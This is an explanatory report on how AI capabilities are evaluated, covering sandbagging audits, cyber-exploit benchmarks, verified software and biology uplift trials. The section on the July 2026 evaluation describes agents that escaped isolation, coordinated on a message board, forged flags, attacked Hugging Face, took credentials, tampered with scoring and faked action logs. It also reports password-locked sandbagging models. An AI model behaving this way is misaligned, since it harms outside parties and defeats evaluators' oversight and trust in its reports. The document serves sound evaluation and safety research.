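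Detecting sandbagging can be difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two, and could try different prompts and examine the models' answers and internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

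Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some honest models also improved, which made them look suspicious, but this matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. Examples from other tasks did not work, which could be a problem for testing superhuman abilities because evaluators may have no correct example to give. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the tests had clear right answers, and that models trained to underperform may be easier to fix than models that underperform for their own reasons.

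### What evaluators can still say

A confirmed success gives a lower bound on a model's ability, provided the model did the intended task. Evaluators have to check this, because AISI found models cheating in cybersecurity tests. The model's real ability may be far higher. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers but have to obey the speed limit, so their record doesn't show how fast they could drive safely.

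Evaluators can also state an upper bound on a model's success rate for a particular amount of effort. For example, they could say, "In 300 independent attempts at tasks drawn at random from this set, with these tools and 16 hours per attempt, the model never succeeded, so its success rate under these conditions is probably below 1%." This is better than saying "The model can't do this," which is too broad. They should also describe what they did to get the model's best performance. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, made a similarly limited claim when it called it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR dated its observations to September 23 and said they relied on access to the model and some information from Anthropic.

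It helps to decide in advance what result would count as dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an Anthropic biology exercise in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

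A safety argument can also rest on more than inability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but it also makes claims about how likely the models are to cause harm and whether safeguards would stop them. The company acknowledges that the covert abilities may be stronger than it believes. Anthropic was also uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher biology threshold, so it released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

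Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1%. They may not be independent, because a model that can hide an ability from evaluators may also be better at evading monitoring.

Safeguards also depend on claims of absence. Anthropic's report that it found no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards again rests on a search that found nothing. Kang and Kim make the same point about sandboxes, where the developer has to show that the program has no unguarded way out, rather than that the program is safe. This may be easier to prove if the ways out are few enough to list and the list matches the real system.

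## Which of these methods work for offensive cyber capability

Testers can try a computer attack on a copy of the target and see whether it works. This makes hacking ability easier to check than most dangerous abilities, and they don't need to know how to write the attack. The methods from chess, mathematics and protein science all have counterparts in cyber, though some carry over better than others. A model that is good at breaking into software may also be able to break into the test, which was never a problem in chess.

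### A working exploit as a witness

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might be able to use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses it. To check an exploit, testers hide a random secret, called a flag, in an isolated copy of the target, where the model can reach it only by breaking in. If the model returns the correct flag, it got in, because the chance of guessing 64 random bits is about 1 in 1.8 × 10^19.

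Kang and Kim compare this to searching for a proof with Lean. In both cases a model proposes candidates, and each one is accepted or rejected by a check that always finishes. But a proof that passes once will always pass, whereas some exploits work only some of the time because they depend on the target's memory layout, which can vary between runs. An exploit that works 30% of the time will fail a single rerun 70% of the time, but it will fail all of ten independent reruns less than 3% of the time. Testers should therefore rerun each exploit on fresh copies of the target and report how often it works.

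*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and the core of the Linux operating system. An AI agent gets the source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with privileges it shouldn't have. To succeed, the agent must capture the flag, and a second AI agent that reads the record of the attempt must judge that it used the assigned flaw. The researchers turned off standard defenses for the main test, then turned them back on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

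| Model | Captured the flag | Used the assigned flaw | Still worked with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

The two best models captured almost the same number of flags, but Mythos Preview did much better at using the assigned flaw. In 69 cases for one model and 90 for the other, the agent broke in without using the assigned flaw, usually through a more useful one nearby. A reader therefore has to know whether a score measures a model's ability to exploit a particular flaw or its ability to break into the program by any route. The first helps a software company decide how urgently to fix the flaw. The second matters more for assessing the model's danger, although some of the extra flags may come from flaws in old software that the model remembered.

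Checking the second requirement takes judgment, unlike checking the flag. Wang and colleagues had people review 58 successful attempts. A GPT-5.5 judge gave the same verdicts on all 58, and a Claude Opus 4.6 judge did on 56. The Claude judge's two mistakes were to accept exploits of unrelated flaws, out of 28 such exploits in the sample. That judge was the only one used for Mythos Preview's attempts. If it wrongly accepted such exploits at the same rate there, the true count would be about 152 instead of 157, so the judge is not a major source of error.

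*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a program instead of an AI judge. It divides the exploitation of 41 V8 flaws into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants, and the program tests each step. To test whether an agent can read memory that should be off limits, for example, the program puts a new random number there and requires the agent to return it. To test whether an input triggers the flaw, it runs the input on versions of V8 from before and after the fix. It runs every test on clean copies, so changes the agent made while experimenting don't count. The steps also show how far a failed attempt got, whereas a pass-or-fail test gives zero both to a model that never reached the faulty code and to one that stopped just short of full control.

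In May 2026, Mythos Preview gained full control with 18 of the 41 flaws, while the best publicly available model did so with one. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Anthropic had the same problem in the spring, when no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview.

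### What a successful run leaves open

A successful run proves that the exploit works on the copy in the test, which may be easier to attack than the real system. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public release. If the experts had not compared the two versions, they would have reported an exploit that had only been shown to work on the test version.

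The severity of a break-in also depends on what the attacker gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of Astra on current software and devices. The tests produced successful exploits that differ greatly in how much harm they could do. One ran code on the server of a widely used database, which could expose everything the server can access. Another ran code inside a browser, but the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need a further exploit to escape it. A third let a phone app change text messages that it only had permission to read.

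Measured reliability depends on how testers count successes. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of Irregular's ten simulations of long attacks, but its average success rate was 59%. The nine-in-ten figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly without consequences, and the average is more relevant to one who may get only one chance.

Real attackers also have to avoid detection, and most tests don't measure this. AISI's simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack in sequence, have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. Irregular tests evasion separately. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the previous model, even though it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. A model's exploit score is therefore a poor guide to its stealth. None of these tests measures how many organizations use the flawed software,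 how quickly they would install a fix or what an attack would cost them.

A failure on ExploitGym may mean only that the agent ran out of time. Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit from two hours to six. Nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks can be solved, because some flaws may be impossible to exploit. All the models together, including the longer runs, solved 239. Mythos Preview solved 157, which is 17% of all the tasks and 66% of those that any model has solved. Its share of the solvable tasks could be anywhere between those two figures.

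### Contests between machines

The closest thing to a chess match between hacking programs was the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in August 2016 by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Seven machines competed without human help. Each received the same flawed programs and had to repair its own copies, keep them running and break into its rivals' copies. A machine's score for each program was the product of three numbers: how well its copy kept working (from 0 to 1), whether that copy stayed secure (2 if nobody broke in, otherwise 1), and how many rivals the machine broke into (from 1 for none to 2 for all six). A machine with a working, secure copy that broke into three rivals would get 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3. If its repairs slowed the program enough to cut the first number to 0.8, it would get 2.4.

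Mayhem, built by a company that Brumley co-founded, won the contest between machines. It then finished last in a contest against 14 human teams. As with chess ratings, its win showed only how it compared with the other machines.

In DARPA's more recent AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' AI systems tried to find and repair 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used open-source software. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. A repair had to block that input without breaking the program. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. The contest provides good evidence about finding and fixing flaws, but the teams did not attack each other, and triggering a flaw takes much less skill than building a full exploit.

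Chess has fixed rules, but a hacking contest can have them only by leaving out some of what real attackers do. DARPA built a simplified operating system for the machines to compete on in its 2016 contest. Real attackers can also trick an employee, buy a stolen password or go after a supplier, and no organizer can list everything an attacker might try.

The two sides' tasks are also unequal, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to block all of them and keep the service running. Chess testers offset unequal positions by having the engines swap colors, and the 2016 contest did something similar by giving every machine the same programs to attack and defend. This makes the comparison between machines fair, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the real world.

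The environment also changes. A chess opening stays the same after a million games, but a defender can fix a software flaw once an attacker has used it. Testers can restore saved copies of the software and the AI agents and rerun a contest, but even thousands of reruns on the same ten programs would teach them little about how the agents would perform on a different program.

A single rating would also hide differences in skill. GPT-5.5 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than Mythos Preview overall, but it solved 22 Linux kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12. Contests are therefore most useful for comparing systems under stated conditions, especially when the systems have to balance attack and defense. They can't establish whether the winner or the loser could break into a particular bank.

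### Flaws that nobody knew about

Most exploit benchmarks use published flaws, so a model may have memorized the answer. In one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled another published flaw and used that to gain full control. OpenAI says Astra's perfect score may be inflated for this reason.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0%, compared with 11.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much Astra had memorized, because the two tests were scored differently. OpenAI describes the new result as a rate of gaining full control, whereas the old score combines five attempts and gives credit for partial progress. The new flaws may also be harder. To isolate the effect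 of memory, testers would have to score old and new flaws of similar difficulty in the same way.

A stricter test, closer to CASP, uses flaws that nobody has reported. The model searches current software, and its maintainers later decide whether the model found a real flaw. Maintainers resemble the laboratories in CASP because they know the system well and usually have no stake in the model's score. If they issue a fix, testers can run the exploit on the versions before and after it. An exploit that works only on the old version probably depends on the flaw they fixed. SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding flaws in JavaScript engines, uses similar comparisons to check inputs that trigger a flaw, but OpenAI found that its public grader could not identify the responsible flaw accurately enough, and added an AI agent to investigate the cause.

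In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. The fixes are strong evidence that the flaws were real. But people ran the audits, so the fixes don't show how much of the work the models did. They also don't show how many of the models' other suggestions were wrong. If maintainers confirm 20 flaws, the model is much more reliable if it reported 25 than if it reported 2,000.

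Counting confirmed flaws also doesn't show how many the model missed. The AI Cyber Challenge organizers could calculate that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws because they knew there were 70. The systems also found 18 real flaws, but nobody knows what share of the real flaws that is. A good evaluation needs planted flaws to measure the share found and real ones to show that the skill extends beyond exercises.

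Testers also struggle to judge difficulty when they don't have the answers. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 tasks on real systems with no planted flaws, sorted by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" tasks and 30% of the "Medium" ones, so the predictions were not very accurate. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" tasks, but seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, even if the tasks are as hard as the label suggests.

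OpenAI and Irregular are withholding details of the flaws Astra found until maintainers have had time to fix them, so outsiders can't confirm the findings yet. Publishing too early can put users at risk. When word of the PHP flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

A developer can make such claims easier to check by immediately publishing a cryptographic hash of each report. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives the same code. After the fix comes out, the developer publishes the report, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that it has not changed since the test. If the developer does this for every report, including those that maintainers later reject, outsiders can also calculate how often the model was right.

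### Software with a correctness proof

Formal proof is the only one of these methods that can rule out every attack of a given kind on a piece of software, but it doesn't measure the attacker's ability.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls which other programs can use the computer's memory and devices. Its developers proved in Isabelle that its C code does only what a formal specification allows. The proof excludes whole classes of common flaws, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. For some processors, further proofs cover the compiled program and show that the kernel can keep programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. They assume that the hardware works as described, that the startup code is correct and that attached devices can't write to memory unchecked. They don't exclude leaks through timing, in which a program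 infers secrets from how long operations take.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested many compilers on random programs and found hundreds of bugs. They found a few in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but none in the verified core after about six years of processor time. The proof doesn't show that the source code is safe, so a security flaw in that code can survive correct compilation.

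Tests in 2026 again found faults outside the proofs. The random tests that exposed the memory error in Lean's runtime also showed that a malicious file could make the verified compression program exhaust the computer's memory. The flaw was in the unverified code that reads archive files. Philipp found that an early version of one AI-written checker still passed verification with its commands for reporting success and failure swapped. The proof covered the checker's decision but not which message it printed, and Philipp then extended it to cover both.

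Attack tests are useful even against verified software such as seL4, because a model that breaks in has probably found a false assumption or a part the proof didn't cover. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the model lacks skill, since there may be no way in.

### The July 2026 evaluation

An agent in a hacking test could attack the test itself, because it has instructions to look for vulnerabilities in software and the test runs on software. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of an evaluation in which agents attacked the systems around the test. Chess engines don't pose this problem because they can't reach the program that records the result.

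OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards to measure what they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used a shared service for installing software to exchange messages and reach the internet. An internal team had noticed some of this in May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realize its importance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, but within days the agents had a new message board.

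*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes findings by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents used the message board in one week. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could give the right answer without exploiting the target, so a correct flag no longer proved that an exploit had worked.

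Some agents had read the ExploitGym paper online and believed that a judge would reject a flag obtained by cheating. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most often to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also tried to tamper with the scorer, replace the target programs with easier ones and falsify the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, though the fakes the investigators saw were clearly trial runs.

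This effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge and checked only the flag. The agents' mistaken belief about the scoring was enough to motivate the attack, so keeping the real scoring rules secret would not have prevented it.

Unsolvable tasks probably contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Evaluators want very hard tasks so that strong models don't all get perfect scores, but they could give agents an acceptable way to report being stuck.

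Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer material the agents accessed was solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark. But the agents also obtained passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to stop the tests.

To protect the score, testers can save the agent's exploit, shut down its environment and run the exploit on a clean copy of the target with a new random flag. Knowing the old flag or having altered the old target would not help the agent. Lean's Comparator protects proof checking in a similar way, by comparing a submission with a statement the submitter could not alter. The tester's machine also needs strong isolation, because a saved exploit is hostile code, and it must be separate from the agent. Philipp warns that the tools guarding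 that project's specifications run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that set out to disable them might succeed.

An agent can harm outsiders during a test even if the test's score is trustworthy. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline and doesn't let agents install software. This is safer, but it may underestimate what an attacker with internet access could do. For that reason, AISI allowed internet access in its own cyber tests, and in one of them, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents as agents improve.

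OpenAI also turned the incident into a test of conduct, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognized the setup, and OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

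## Which of these methods work for weapons-relevant biology

A tester can check an exploit by running it on a copy of the target, but no such copy exists for the targets of a biological weapon. The conclusive test of a design would be to observe its effect on living people, animals or crops, and nobody may lawfully or ethically run that test.

Evaluators therefore rely on proxies, which are safe or inexpensive measurements used in place of the outcome that matters. Medical researchers use proxies too, but they can compare them with real outcomes. After enough clinical trials, a drug company knows roughly how often a promising laboratory result leads to a useful drug. Nobody can collect such figures for weapons, so evaluators have to use judgment to estimate actual harm from a model's score.

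### Experiments that the rules exclude

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*), rules out building a weapon to test whether an AI model's design works. In Article I, countries promise never to make, store or acquire biological agents or toxins in kinds and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (treaty copy from Kenya's interior ministry, 2024). This leaves room for vaccine research. Countries also promise never to make, store or acquire weapons or delivery equipment designed for hostile use, and that promise has no exception for peaceful purposes.

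National rules restrict less extreme experiments. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) ends federal funding for experiments that would make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. If an experiment only might do so, an independent panel must review it first and should finish within 90 days where practicable. Agencies have 180 days to write detailed rules, and an earlier suspension of such research continues until the new system is in place.

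The policy generally doesn't prohibit work done entirely on a computer, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designs in a laboratory. An evaluator would need that step to get an answer key. Privately funded work is outside the funding ban, though the government strongly encourages private institutions to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that those that don't may lose federal money later.

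### Why games and proofs carry over poorly

Unlike chess, a contest between biological attackers and defenders has no rule that determines who won, and the only experiment that could show whether an attack worked is forbidden. The two sides also can't switch roles as chess engines do, because causing an outbreak and stopping one take different skills and resources.

The closest substitute is an exercise scored by judges. In one that Anthropic describes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist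 teams on every measure.

The exercise suggests that a model can make up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge, but five teams provide little evidence. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that result would occur by chance one time in ten. The graders judged written plans, so the exercise doesn't show whether any of them would have protected a crop.

A proof assistant needs a formal statement to check, and nobody has one for "harmful" or for "works in a living organism". Whether something causes disease depends on the dose, the route into the body, the person's immune system and much else that biologists can't yet describe completely, let alone in a formal language.

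To prevent dangerous uses of AI, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that powerful AI systems, and the machines they control, should act only when a proof shows that the action meets a safety specification. A machine that makes DNA, for example, could refuse any order that lacks such a proof. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model it is based on. He argued that nobody has a model of the human body detailed enough to prove what a given molecule would do to it.

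Dickson's objection is convincing for proofs that a molecule is harmless, but weaker for proofs about software. A company that sells DNA could prove that its program checks every order against a list of dangerous sequences. The proof would rule out some failures, but it couldn't show that no dangerous sequence is missing from the list, which is a claim about biology.

### Blind tests with harmless answers

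Blind prediction carries over best, because laboratories constantly produce results that are harmless and unpublished. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* cites CASP as a precedent for scoring machines against experimental data instead of expert intuition.

Anthropic already uses two such tests to assess weapons risk. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, holds the unpublished results and grades the answers. In the first test, the model gets RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but isn't told what the score measures. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people with skills in both biology and machine learning. On prediction, Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of those people, and one of its attempts outscored all of them.

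In the second test, the model is given 1,000 variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. It estimates the chance that each variant will assemble properly, and can submit its answers only once. Using only its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than a standard program trained on protein sequences. No people have taken this test, so it can't show how the model compares with experts.

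The results also depend on the resources people and models get. People had two to three hours for the RNA task. The models had a similar limit in the main test, but Anthropic also ran a version that gave them 24 hours and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Under those conditions, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.

Laboratories can also make and measure a model's designs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which Claude models designed proteins to bind to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or 27%. On one target, a model's success rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for human competition entrants. The binding measurements are solid evidence that the models can design working proteins. The comparison with people is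 weaker, because Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 hours on specialized processors in one version of the test, and the entrants may have had much less.

### A worked design

A blind test that compares a model with experts could work as follows:

1. An independent laboratory plans a large set of harmless experiments, such as whether small changes to a laundry enzyme make it work better in cold water.
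2. Biologists with no stake in the model turn each experiment into a question with a definite answer, and fix the scoring rules.
3. The model and the experts answer the same questions, with stated tools and time limits.
4. A third party locks the answers and publishes a hash of them, so that nobody can change them later.
5. The laboratory runs each experiment several times and discards a question if the repeats disagree by more than a limit set in advance.
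6. The third party scores the answers and publishes the results.

Because the laboratory waits until the answers are locked, nobody can leak the results or train a model on them.

The number of questions depends on how big a difference the test has to detect. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and specialists to predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The specialists were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* in accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level, a test needs about

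n = 7.84 × v / d²

questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a single question. If the model is right 26% of the time, the experts 20%, and their successes are unrelated, *v* is 0.26 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.80, or about 0.352. Since *d* is 0.06, the test needs about 770 questions.

In practice, the model and the experts will tend to find the same questions easy. If exactly one side is right on 20% of the questions, *v* falls to 0.20 − 0.06², or about 0.196, and 430 questions are enough. But if the questions come in groups of ten from related experiments, each new question adds less information. With a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8.

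| Difference to detect | Assumption | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% vs. 20% | Successes unrelated | About 80 |
| 26% vs. 20% | Successes unrelated | About 770 |
| 26% vs. 20% | Exactly one side right on 20% of questions | About 430 |
| 26% vs. 20% | As above, in related groups of ten | About 1,200 |

At 20 minutes per question, 1,200 questions would take 400 hours of expert time, or 20 hours each for 20 experts.

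The test should also require a confidence level for each answer, because someone choosing which experiment to run next needs to know which predictions to trust. In *SciPredict*, the specialists were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and on only 5% of those they considered impossible to predict without an experiment. The models could not make this distinction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models results from published studies and asked for the probability that biological hypotheses were true. Without extra training, the models' probabilities were about as accurate as always giving the overall share of hypotheses that are true. If that share is 30%, answering "30%" every time is right on average but doesn't help anyone tell a good hypothesis from a bad one.

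The test would take six months if preparing the questions took two months, answering them two weeks, running the experiments three months and scoring the answers two weeks. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, according to METR (2026). A laboratory could save time by running the experiments beforehand, but it would then have to keep the results secret. It would also need new questions for each round, because the developer could have kept the old ones.

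A high score would show that the model predicts this kind of result better than these experts do under these conditions. The same skill might help someone design something harmful, so a rising score is a reason to investigate further. But the score wouldn't show that the skill extends to dangerous organisms, that a user could turn a prediction into a physical product, or that the product would harm anyone. A low score wouldn't rule out danger either, because someone who copies a known weapon doesn't need to predict anything new.

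### Question sets that no longer rule anything out

Most biology tests are still sets of questions written by experts. METR reports that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts averaged 22%. The experts' average is better than it looks, because an answer counts only if it identifies every true statement in a list. With five statements, a random guess succeeds one time in 32.

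The experts' low average could mean that the questions are very hard, or that experts disagree about the right answers, which would cast doubt on the answer key. The score alone doesn't show which is true, and an experiment would be more convincing than another expert's opinion. Automatic grading can add further errors. Anthropic plans to retire a DNA-design test partly because its grader may pass designs that wouldn't work and fail some that would.

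Evaluators can get a more reliable answer key by planting errors themselves, because they then know what went wrong. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes 108 questions in which the evaluators put a serious mistake into a common laboratory procedure, described the bad result and asked how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42%, and every model tested at the time scored lower. However, real experiments often fail for reasons nobody knows.

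OpenAI also used 350 unpublished virology questions. People averaged 40% on them, and every model did better. OpenAI blocked certain websites during the test, used a program to flag possible cheating and had people review every flagged case. These precautions make the scores more trustworthy, but they can't show whether someone who reads a correct answer could carry it out.

When models scored below experts on such tests, companies could use the results as evidence that the risk was low. Now that models score above experts, METR argues, the tests are no longer enough to assess the risk, because a model that gives excellent advice may still be of little use to someone who can't do the work.

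### Trials with novices

Two studies from February 2026 measured what novices could do with access to mid-2025 AI models, which are now far out of date.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems solved on a computer. Some could use several AI models and the internet, and others only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI as well, or about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

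Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one set of molecular biology questions, they scored 49% alone, and novices using them scored 25%. The novices' scores therefore reflected their skill with AI as well as the models' knowledge. In the study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

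*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented stages of work with viruses. The only virus they made was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

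The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times it. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through the stages of most tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

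The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

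The two studies are good evidence that a large gain on written problems doesn't guarantee a large gain in the lab. They don't show how much today's models would help, or what a more skilled user could do with them. METR, whose account comes from one of the trial's organizers, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to help interpret the results of faster tests. Trials with expert teams would be harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

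Until such trials exist, companies depend on experts' ratings. Of the three chemistry experts who rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four. The biology experts' median rating was two. With panels this small, one expert's opinion can noticeably change the result.

### From the parts to the whole

Each of these tests measures part of what a weapons project would involve. Suppose a harmless project has ten steps, and a person using AI has a 90% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent and each allows only one attempt, the chance of completing the project is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the person can recognize a failure and try each step up to three times, the chance rises to 99%. The same scores on individual steps can therefore mean very different chances of completing the project, and an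 untested eleventh step could reduce the chance to zero.

The steps may also not be independent. If 60% of people can do one step and 50% can do another, the share who can do both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. A step can also succeed by its own standard but produce something the next step can't use. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

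Hong and colleagues kept their tasks separate, simplified some of them and supplied the laboratory and materials. Their participants therefore never had to set up a laboratory or turn five results into one product. Evaluators could test whether people can combine the steps by asking them to complete a harmless project from beginning to end, though a weapon might still require something that the harmless project didn't.

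Failing at one step doesn't rule out overall success either. The person might find help with that step or take a route that avoids it. To establish that a step is a real barrier, an evaluator has to show that every practical route includes it, which is another absence claim.

Connecting test results with actual harm requires assumptions, and stating them as numbers gives others something specific to dispute. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That estimate is still a guess, and forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the trial's core tasks, well above the real figures.

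### When the answer key is dangerous

Evaluators of weapons-relevant biology often can't publish their questions and answers as CASP does. A list of which dangerous designs work would help the people the test is meant to guard against, and even a detailed account of where novices got stuck could help the next novice.

Keeping the key secret isn't enough if people can query it. Lean lets an AI system try one proof after another until the kernel accepts one. An automated checker that reliably recognized working weapons would allow the same kind of search, even if it answered only "yes" or "no". Such a checker would therefore be a hazard itself, and its developers would have to restrict who could use it and how often.

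Evaluators have so far dealt with this by publishing selectively. Zhang and colleagues reported overall scores and left out operational details, arguing that hiding the result altogether would make it harder for others to prepare safeguards. Hong and colleagues got approval to publish from an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. US policy also directs institutions that receive federal research money not to release information that would compromise national security.

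Outsiders then have to trust scores they can't recompute. A developer could reduce this problem by giving independent reviewers access to the full questions and answers, and by publishing a hash of the test beforehand. Harmless blind tests don't need this secrecy once they are over, so organizers can publish every question, prediction and result, then start the next round with new experiments.
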